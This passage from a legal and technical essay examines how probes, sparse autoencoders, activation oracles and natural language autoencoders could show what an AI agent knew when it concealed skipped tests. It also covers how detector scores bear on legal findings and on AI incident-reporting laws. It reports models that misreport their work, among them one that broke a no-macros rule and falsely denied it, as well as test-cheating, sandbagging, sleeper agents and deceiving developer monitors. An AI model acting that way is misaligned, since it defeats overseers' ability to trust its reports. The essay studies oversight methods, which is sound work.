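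Larger detectors have a similar weakness. Hopkins and colleagues trained whole language models to recognise lies, and the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for types of lie in the training data. For other types it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on more varied lies did not help. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each type of lie, such as a model denying that it can do something.

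Building a probe from a simple contrast can reduce the dependence on examples. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered "yes" in one text and "no" in another. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The probes worked well on them even without examples of the misbehaviour. Anthropic left open whether the probes would work as well on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

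An earlier idea was to do without labels entirely, which would be very useful for facts that no person can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search. It takes a question, adds "yes" to make one statement and "no" to make another, and trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. Training looks for the probe with the lowest score on this formula:

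(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both statements scores 0.25, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 scores only 0.0025. Training the probe doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct.

However, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that many features other than truth satisfy the formula equally well. For example, if a text mentions what a character called Alice thinks, exactly one of the two statements agrees with Alice. In the paper's experiments, the method often found the character's opinion instead of the truth, which is the human simulator problem again, this time in a probe.

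Later methods have not solved this problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for getting true answers from models on tasks that humans cannot supervise, including some that train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. No technique did reliably well on all three of their challenges, which were meant to be realistic.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7% for a method that combines several ways of examining activations, but its claims need careful reading. It credits Mallen and colleagues (2023) with introducing both the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which dates from 2021, and contrast-consistent search, which dates from 2022. The abstract gives an average gain of 6.2 percentage points over contrast-consistent search, while the results in the main table average 9.4. More importantly,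 the paper's formulas find the relevant activations by comparing the correct answer with incorrect ones, so an investigator would already have to know the fact in question to use them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that is meant to list everything an activation contains, whereas a probe detects only what its designer had in mind. The autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of features, almost all of which are zero at any one time. For example, it might turn 4,096 unlabelled numbers into 65,536 features, with only a few dozen active. Another model then names each feature from texts that activate it strongly, so the investigator gets a list of topics such as "software errors" or "government regulation".

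A sparse autoencoder helped in one of the cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe. Some of their models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With conversation alone, the investigator found this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in eight. On average, though, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model in the benchmark.

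One reason is that an investigator still has to work out what the features mean. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

A concept may also have no feature of its own. An autoencoder learns features for ideas that come up often in its training text, and "this test was skipped but I am reporting it as passed" is probably not one of them. The developer might see separate features for tests, omissions and success, but an honest test report could activate the same combination.

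### Models that describe activations in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to interpret another model's activations. These models take the activations and a question in plain English, and reply in plain English. The developer could feed in the activations from when the agent wrote its report and ask whether any tests had been skipped.

The oracle's training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to reconstruct the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion, which is a small amount of computing for a developer.

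They tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models. On those models, the best earlier method of reading activations was usually the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model directly into likely next words.

| Method | Encoded instruction | User's gender | Secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling an answer or the user's turn | over 90% | over 90% | mostly failed |
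| Best earlier method of reading activations | 52% | better than reading replies alone | 4% |
| Activation oracle | 59% | better than earlier methods | 21% |

So the oracles were the best way of reading activations, but for the encoded instruction they found much less than a well-chosen prefilled sentence did. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and, because nobody trained them to express doubt, tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

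Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations from that exchange. For version B, this suggests that the developer should examine activations from when the agent was processing the test results and writing its report. Activations from a later interview might contain only a refusal or a denial.

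The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this because they don't use a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first turns an activation into a short written description, and the second produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction.

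The closeness score compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. A good description therefore captures much of what the activation contains, although the training does not directly reward it for being true.

One of their examples closely resembles the test-log case. In Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on its own result. A separate method of tracing influences inside the model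 supported this. Deception and incorrectness appeared in the descriptions only where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

In another case, a test version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the work. Examples like these are the best evidence so far that a search of activations can find information that is relevant to a disclosure duty and that the model has not stated.

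The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, when the model was reading about Korean royal records, they named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The method might well show that an agent was thinking about missing results, but it isn't reliable enough to establish that twelve tests were skipped, which is the detail a disclosure would need.

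The method also takes a lot of computing. The main stage of training for a model with 27 billion weights took 16 high-end chips a day and a half, or about 580 chip-hours. The method then generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) to describe each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of description. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, so somebody has to choose which parts to examine.

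However, the method may show what the model had registered at the time better than questioning it later would, because the describing model sees a single activation and has less opportunity to add its own reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer this only as speculation and accept that the describing model could still infer things the activation did not contain.

### Why planted secrets may be easier to find

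In the best-known test with human investigators, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount.

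According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success on this model relied crucially on access to its training data, where an investigator could find the invented research. AI investigators with a natural language autoencoder sometimes identified the objective without the data but failed in most runs. Sparse autoencoders did not help. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later stage of the model's processing picked up individual biases but missed the idea connecting them.

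A developer searching its own model can look at the training data, so it is realistic to assume that access. The data would not help with the skipped tests, because they were skipped after training ended.

Training a secret into a model can also make the secret unusually easy to find. Brief training on one subject tends to make that subject appear in the model's activations even in conversations about something else, so an investigator can look for concepts that are active but absent from the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues found that this had distorted their first results. Reading activations had worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model until they mixed unrelated conversations into its training.

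How often investigators succeed depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *AuditBench*, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over all the tools, on models that had learned their habit by reading documents about it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On this second group, investigators did worse with most tools than with conversation alone. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has come to conceal something without anyone planning it.

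There is also some doubt about whether the planted models are concealing anything. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Training may instead have changed that representation, or only taught the model to produce the words. *Did you lie?*, a post by Cooney, Africa and Irving, argues that this makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether the detector succeeded or failed. Of the seven families of planted models it surveyed, most showed only limited evidence of holding the belief they were supposed to be lying about.

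Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B explained some code and said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake.

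They collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly notes that activation oracles have not yet brought clear gains to AI investigators. It still expects a capable investigator with many tools to be hard to deceive.

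The researchers' explanation is that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, so there is no out-of-place concept to notice. The tools generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

This is a serious warning, but it is less damaging for the test-log case than it first appears. The developer wants to know whether the agent registered that twelve tests did not run, and doesn't need to know why it then reported 400 passes. The tools seem better at showing which ideas are present than at showing what caused what. But the skipped tests would also be part of the agent's ordinary input, so looking for something out of place would not work. The most relevant evidence would come from planting faults in the test runs on the developer's own system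 while leaving the agent unchanged.

### Hit rates and false alarms

A regulator would want to know how often each method finds a real omission and how often it falsely reports one. The studies give a fair amount of evidence on the first question and very little on the second. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that a secret existed, and the investigator in *AuditBench* could succeed with only one correct prediction out of ten, so neither success rate shows how often the method would report a secret in a model that had none.

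AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, so it cannot replace the hit rate and false alarm rate. Both rates depend on the score at which the developer decides to raise an alarm, and a detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor hit rate or false alarm rate at that score.

One of the few usable figures comes from a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which wrongly flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, or 4%. Both were about designing evaluations, so the mistakes were understandable. With so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The same method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 actual evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can convert these results into hit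 rates, because there is no independent record of what the model had registered.

The evidence on cost fairly clearly supports starting a search with varied questions and prefilled answers. These methods are cheap, need no access to activations, and found more than the expensive tools in most of the comparisons. A developer that skipped them would struggle to call its search reasonable. It is much harder to argue that a reasonable search must already include natural language autoencoders. Probes, however, are cheap enough that the main objection to them is reliability.

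The figures in the table come from different models and tasks, so a higher number does not make one method better than another. A blank cell does not mean that nobody has measured the rate.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Chat | Very low | 35.5% of audits (Sheshadri and colleagues) | |
| Prefilled answers | Control over the start of the reply | Low | 51.6% of audits with a helper model; over 90% on two of three planted secrets | |
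| Confessions | Ability to train the model | A training run, then low | 74.3% (Particle News) | |
| Visible reasoning | The reasoning text | Low | | |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Very low once trained | | |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Moderate, plus work to interpret the features | | |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 10 to 90 chip-hours of training | 59% for an encoded instruction; 21% for a secret word | |
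| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | About 580 chip-hours for a mid-sized model, and slow to run | | About 4%, from 50 conversations |

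## From a detector's score to a finding of knowledge

Suppose the developer runs a probe over the saved activations in version B of the test-log case, and the probe scores the run 0.93 out of 1 for skipped tests. A regulator obtains the result and argues that the developer should have disclosed the gap. A tribunal (the court or other body that decides the dispute) would then have to use that score to make a finding about what was known.

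### What the tribunal would have to find

The regulator would have to show that the information was present in the agent, meaning that something in its activations depended on whether the twelve tests ran. A probe that works on known cases is fairly direct evidence of this.

Showing that the agent registered the information as true is harder. An agent can represent the idea of skipped tests without treating any test as skipped, perhaps because it has just read a manual that warns about the problem or has considered the possibility and rejected it. If the agent tried to restart the skipped tests, that would be much better evidence than the score.

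The information must also concern what the report omitted, and it must have been available to the agent when it wrote the report. The agent might have registered that some tests were skipped, but in an earlier trial run that has nothing to do with the report. Or it might have registered the right fault on Tuesday but had no trace of it in its input when it wrote the report on Friday. Activations from the time of writing are therefore better evidence than activations from earlier in the task.

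A rule that binds the agent itself requires all of this, but under a reasonable search rule the regulator might succeed without proving that the agent registered anything as true. If a careful developer would have run the probe, investigated a flag and found the configuration fault, then the search should have revealed the gap regardless of what the agent registered.

An insurer must prove that the insured failed to disclose something the insured knew or ought to have known. Under the Insurance Act, the insurer must also show that it would otherwise have acted differently and, if it wants the harsher remedies, that the breach was deliberate or reckless. Each of these must be more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. English courts apply the same standard to serious allegations, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Re B* in 2008, but they take into account how unlikely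 the alleged event was to begin with. In a criminal case the prosecutor has to make the court sure, so a flag that was enough for an insurer could easily fail.

### Why most flags can be false

How unlikely the event was to begin with matters a great deal for detectors. Suppose that 1% of agents' reports hide something, and that a probe has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These figures are invented, but they are better than most of the measured ones. Out of 10,000 reports:

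| | Reports | Flagged, 5% false alarms | Flagged, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide something | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Hide nothing | 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are real | | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% | 90 ÷ 189 = 48% |

With the 5% false alarm rate, about 85% of the flagged reports are innocent, and an insurer that relied on the flag alone would lose. Even at 1% it would narrowly lose. For a flagged report to be more likely guilty than innocent, the false alarm rate has to be below 0.01 × 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.9%.

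Showing that a rate is that low takes a fair amount of testing. A developer would need to test the probe on about 330 runs that it knows are complete, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.9%. The natural language autoencoder's 4% came from 50 conversations.

The developer trained the probe on runs, half of which had skipped tests. In a set like that, 95% of the probe's flags would be correct. A probe score of 0.93 might therefore be an accurate probability for the training set but far too high for ordinary reports, where omissions are rare.

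Nobody knows whether 1% of reports really hide something, however, and a party to a dispute will argue about that figure. If the regulator could show that this agent had misreported one in five of its earlier runs, the same flag, at a 5% false alarm rate, would mean an 82% chance of a real omission. I expect most of the argument to be about how common concealment is, since the tribunal has to estimate that but can measure a probe's error rates.

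### What corroboration adds, and what a clean result is worth

A second piece of evidence can help more than a better probe. Suppose that, among the 585 flagged reports above, the computing bill is too low for the claimed number of tests in 80% of the 90 real omissions but only 4% of the 495 innocent runs. That gives 72 real omissions and about 20 innocent runs, so a report with both a flag and a low bill has about a 78% chance (72 of 92) of being a real omission.

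This works because the bill comes from a different system, so its errors should be independent of the probe's. A second probe trained on the same examples might flag exactly the same innocent reports, in which case the probability would stay at 15%.

A developer might rely on a clean result in its defence. If the method finds 90% of omissions, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged reports have an omission, so a clean result lowers the chance of one from 1% to about 0.1%. If the method finds only a fifth of omissions, which is roughly how often activation oracles found the secret word, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.8%.

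But a clean result that is only weak evidence may still help the developer under a reasonable search rule. If a careful developer would have used only that method, the search was reasonable and revealed nothing. The regulator would have to argue that a developer who knew how much the method missed should also have tried another.

### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tried to turn this kind of measurement into a general test. Perrier starts from the notebook argument that Diamantis also used, and adds that a company knows a fact to the extent that it can establish it efficiently and reliably.

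The calculation looks at a method the company could use, such as software that retrieves documents, generates a summary of them and verifies the summary. Each stage has an error rate, and they combine as follows:

total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

With errors of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the chance that every stage works is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.77, so the total error is about 0.23. Perrier then applies a discount for cost, measured against a reference time that depends on the context:

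score = (1 − total error) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference time)

If the search takes exactly the reference time, the score is 0.77 ÷ 2, or about 0.38. If it takes a tenth of that time, the score is 0.77 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.70. The company's score for a fact is the score of the best method available to it.

Each legal standard then gets its own condition. A company has actual knowledge if it ran the method and a cautious estimate of the score passes a high threshold. It has constructive knowledge if some available method would have passed a reasonableness threshold, even if nobody ran it. Wilful blindness requires evidence that the company deliberately avoided a method with a score close to 1. Recklessness covers relying on a method despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. One of Perrier's examples of wilful blindness is a manager who tells a data scientist not to run a simple test for a drug's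 side effect. This closely resembles the case of the safety manager who told a colleague to leave the log alone.

The formula assumes that the three errors are independent, and Perrier accepts that a company should measure the combined error directly if they are not. The assumption makes only a moderate difference in this example, since the total error must lie between 0.10 and 0.25. A more serious problem is that the formula treats the verifier as another source of error. Without the verifier, the total error would be about 0.15, so adding one makes the score worse. Yet if the verifier rejects 90% of wrong summaries and 10% of correct ones, about 98% of the summaries it accepts are correct. Independence matters more here, because a verifier built on the same model as the summariser may accept the summariser's mistakes.

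A single error rate also doesn't account for the base rate of omissions. A program that always answers "nothing is hidden" would cost almost nothing to run and would never find an omission, but it would be wrong about only 1% of the 10,000 reports and so score about 0.99.

Perrier leaves the thresholds open and suggests that regulatory guidance and enforcement practice could inform them. If a court set the threshold for constructive knowledge at 0.5, the company in the example would lack knowledge at a score of 0.38 and have it at 0.70. But the court could produce the same change by making the reference time ten times longer, even if the search stayed the same. The numbers make the court's judgement easier to see, but the court still has to make it.

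Discounting the score for search time makes little sense for actual knowledge. If a company spends ten times the reference time on a search and gets an answer that is certainly right, the score is only 0.09, although anyone who has read the answer knows the fact.

Counting unused methods is easier to defend, because a reasonable search can include checks that a company never made. Perrier gives the example of a bank that saves money by keeping an old system for detecting money laundering after its competitors have moved to much better ones. But the formula starts from a fact that somebody has already identified. A company can run any number of cheap checks on its files, and after something goes wrong, someone can always name the one it should have run. That is a poor excuse for a developer that never counted its test results, which is an obvious check, but a much better one for a developer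 that never trained a probe for a type of fault nobody had thought of.

Perrier's simulation compares two invented companies searching 62 invented documents, with simulated search times, so it does not test any of this against real cases. The most practical part of the proposal is probably the "validation certificate", a record of a method's cost and the upper limit on each of its error rates, based on cases outside its training data. The number of test runs needed to set those limits depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Perrier suggests, would require about 18,000 clean runs with no false alarms to establish a false-alarm rate below 0.9%, whereas the binomial calculation behind the earlier figure needs about 330.

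### Whether a court would admit the result

Perrier designed the certificate with American evidence law in mind. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. The judge can consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether experts generally accept it.

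Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has expressly required the party offering the testimony to show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

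Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but it may not apply when nobody with expertise testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

A proposed Rule 707 would have closed the gap by applying the same reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, and many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some critics also feared that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

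In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward for now. It produced a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Officials may abandon the project before then, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes them as "inching toward mothballing" it.

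The committee's draft note still helps show how a judge might treat a probe. It advises courts to find, in most cases, that an AI process is not reliable enough if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The party offering the evidence can overcome this with an expert who explains how the system was trained and with validation studies that show a low error rate. The note also tells judges to ask whether those studies were done in circumstances similar enough to the case. This is likely to be the hardest question for a probe tested only on deliberately planted faults.

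A probe could pass all these tests and still prove very little. A judge might reasonably admit a method with a 5% false alarm rate, and a juror might then assume that a flag is 95% likely to be right, when the figure in the example is 15%. English civil courts have no direct equivalent of *Daubert*. The judge allows expert evidence that the case reasonably requires and, usually without a jury, decides how much weight to give it.

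### Who holds the evidence

The insurer or regulator has to prove its case, but the developer has the model, the activations and the staff who understand them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) finds a recurring problem in disputes over AI and other automated systems. Courts will not order access until a party has shown why it needs it, which the party cannot do without evidence that only access would provide.

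Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 cases, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In *Chubbs*, a California appeal court reasoned in 2015 that published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough without the source code.

A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. It noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies. The defence also pointed to FST, a similar program that an outside expert had been able to audit only because another court had ordered disclosure of its source code. FST discarded some of the less informative DNA data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty, and its documentation did not mention this.

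An AI developer's figures for its own probe raise the same concern, because the developer chooses which runs to test and has an interest in the result. This is a good reason to give outside auditors access to a model's internals. An auditor who can only chat with the agent in version B cannot establish what it registered during the original run. With the weights and the original text, the auditor could train a separate probe and measure its false alarms on runs the developer did not select.

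But access to the model may not be enough. Cen and colleagues note that developers also have data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure that their opponents usually lack. They add that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a developer that refuses to hand over its weights could take 400 test runs from the auditor, process them on its own computers under supervision, and return only the probe's scores. No substitute will help if the developer has deleted the activations and retired the model.

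### Internals or tested behaviour

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that evidence from a model's internals should inform, but not decide, whether an AI system may be used. They think permission should depend on calibrated verification: independent checks of a specific use, continued monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. In their view, if any of these is missing, strength in the others cannot make up for it.

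Their main analogy is with surgeons. A hospital relies on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to stop a surgeon, and doesn't need a theory of her brain before letting her operate. They add that understanding a model's internals may not change what it does, citing a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between detecting hazard information inside a model and its output behaviour.

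This is a strong argument about when to allow a system to be used, but a disclosure duty raises a different question. A patient mainly needs to know whether a surgeon operates well, but if she leaves an instrument inside the patient and doesn't mention it, a tribunal will want to know whether she noticed. For disclosure, the 53-point gap is a reason to examine the model's internals, because a model that holds information about a hazard without acting on it in its output is close to the agent in version B.

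Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural evaluations have weaknesses too. They cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could distinguish evaluation transcripts from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. An agent that recognises an evaluation might honestly report skipped tests only while it is being evaluated.

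Their view is more persuasive when applied to the probe itself. A tribunal mainly needs independent figures for how often the probe is right in the kind of case before it. A regulator that mainly wants to know whether the new model is safe could have someone else rerun the 400 tests and avoid the question of knowledge.

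## What AI reporting laws require developers to know or find out

Laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents usually set a deadline. If it ran from the incident itself, a developer could miss it before anyone there had heard of the problem. Legislators have mostly tied the deadline to a moment such as "discovering" the incident, and this wording serves as the knowledge condition. The US state laws do not define it, so nothing like sections 4 to 6 of the Insurance Act settles who must know or how hard they must look.

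### Who has to report, and what

Three US states have passed very similar laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as possible targets of a federal executive order against state AI regulation.

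All three apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", and most kinds involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to objections to the bill by narrowing some categories to incidents that cause harm.

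The exception is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", which a developer must report even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. These laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

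This category is the closest to the test-log case, but the agent may have been confused rather than deceptive, and twelve missing tests may not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The Mythos 5 incident would probably fall outside the category because the model's fake accounts targeted the maintainer of an outside project, not Anthropic.

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer knows about an incident works badly when the incident is a model deceiving the developer. The better the model deceives, the longer the developer takes to find out and the later the report is due. If the developer never finds out, it never has to report the deception.

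### Discovering an incident, or learning enough to believe in it

SB 53 requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The natural reading is that this requires actual knowledge, meaning that somebody at the developer must find out that the incident happened. The Assembly committee's synopsis gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would remove the knowledge condition, but the same document later gives the correct wording.

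A regulator could argue that "discovering" includes what the developer should have discovered. California courts sometimes read the word that way when they decide whether someone has sued too late. However, American rule-makers can make this explicit in reporting rules when they want to. Federal health privacy rules, for example, treat an organisation as discovering a data breach on the first day it would have known about the breach with reasonable diligence, but SB 53 has no such provision.

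New York's wording changed twice. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version passed in June 2025, which gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, described a deadline of 72 hours from "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, a developer could have postponed the deadline by delaying its determination.

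The final text closes most of that gap. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Act does not specify which applies if these happen on different days. The earlier one should apply, because otherwise a developer that already had the facts could wait for its own determination. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test, also with a 72-hour deadline.

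The reasonable-belief test is a "reason to know" standard, so the safety manager who read both the agent's report and the computing bill has probably learned enough to start the reporting period in New York and Illinois, even though she never compared them. In California, she has discovered nothing until she compares them. If nobody has learned the facts, the reporting period has not started in any of the three states.

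All three laws also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois therefore seem to require actual knowledge for the most urgent reports, while reason to know is enough for the rest. This odd result may be an accident, since both states appear to have taken the 24-hour rule from California.

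None of the laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. American agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs, which is broader than section 4(3) of the Insurance Act. If an engineer opened the log and understood it, the reporting period would probably begin in New York or Illinois, even if the engineer didn't tell a manager. An AI agent is not an employee, and nothing in these laws suggests that a developer learns what is in the log when an agent processes it.

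### When someone else has modified the model

Hochul's memo also described a provision for models that an unaffiliated third party had modified. A developer's report on an incident involving such a model could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident. Such limitations can arise when a company downloads a model, retrains it and runs it on its own computers. That company has the logs and activations, and the original developer may first hear about an incident in the news.

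The provision is not in the final text. Its omission probably matters little in practice, because a report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A developer can explain in the description what it does not know, and can file an amended report later. However, it has no assurance that a report with gaps satisfies the law. The New York Department of Financial Services, which will administer the Act, could still provide that assurance through its rulemaking power.

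### The European triggers

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Both sets of rules cover "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The definition of a serious incident does not list deception of the developer as a separate category.

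Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the business using the system, "becomes aware" of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days. I read this as requiring actual knowledge of the incident but only a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it, so a provider that knows about an injury cannot wait for proof that its system was responsible.

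Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Providers of these models must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay", though the Article sets no number of days. This implies a modest duty to search, because a provider can hardly keep track of incidents without looking for them.

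Providers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice and use it to show compliance. It adds reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, which start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and incident databases.

### Search duties elsewhere in the same laws

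The state laws require developers to look for problems through their clauses on frontier AI frameworks, not their clauses on incident reports. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and identifies incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

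The laws let developers choose how to assess and manage these risks. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 requires developers only to explain whether and how they do so. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and in New York and Illinois it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

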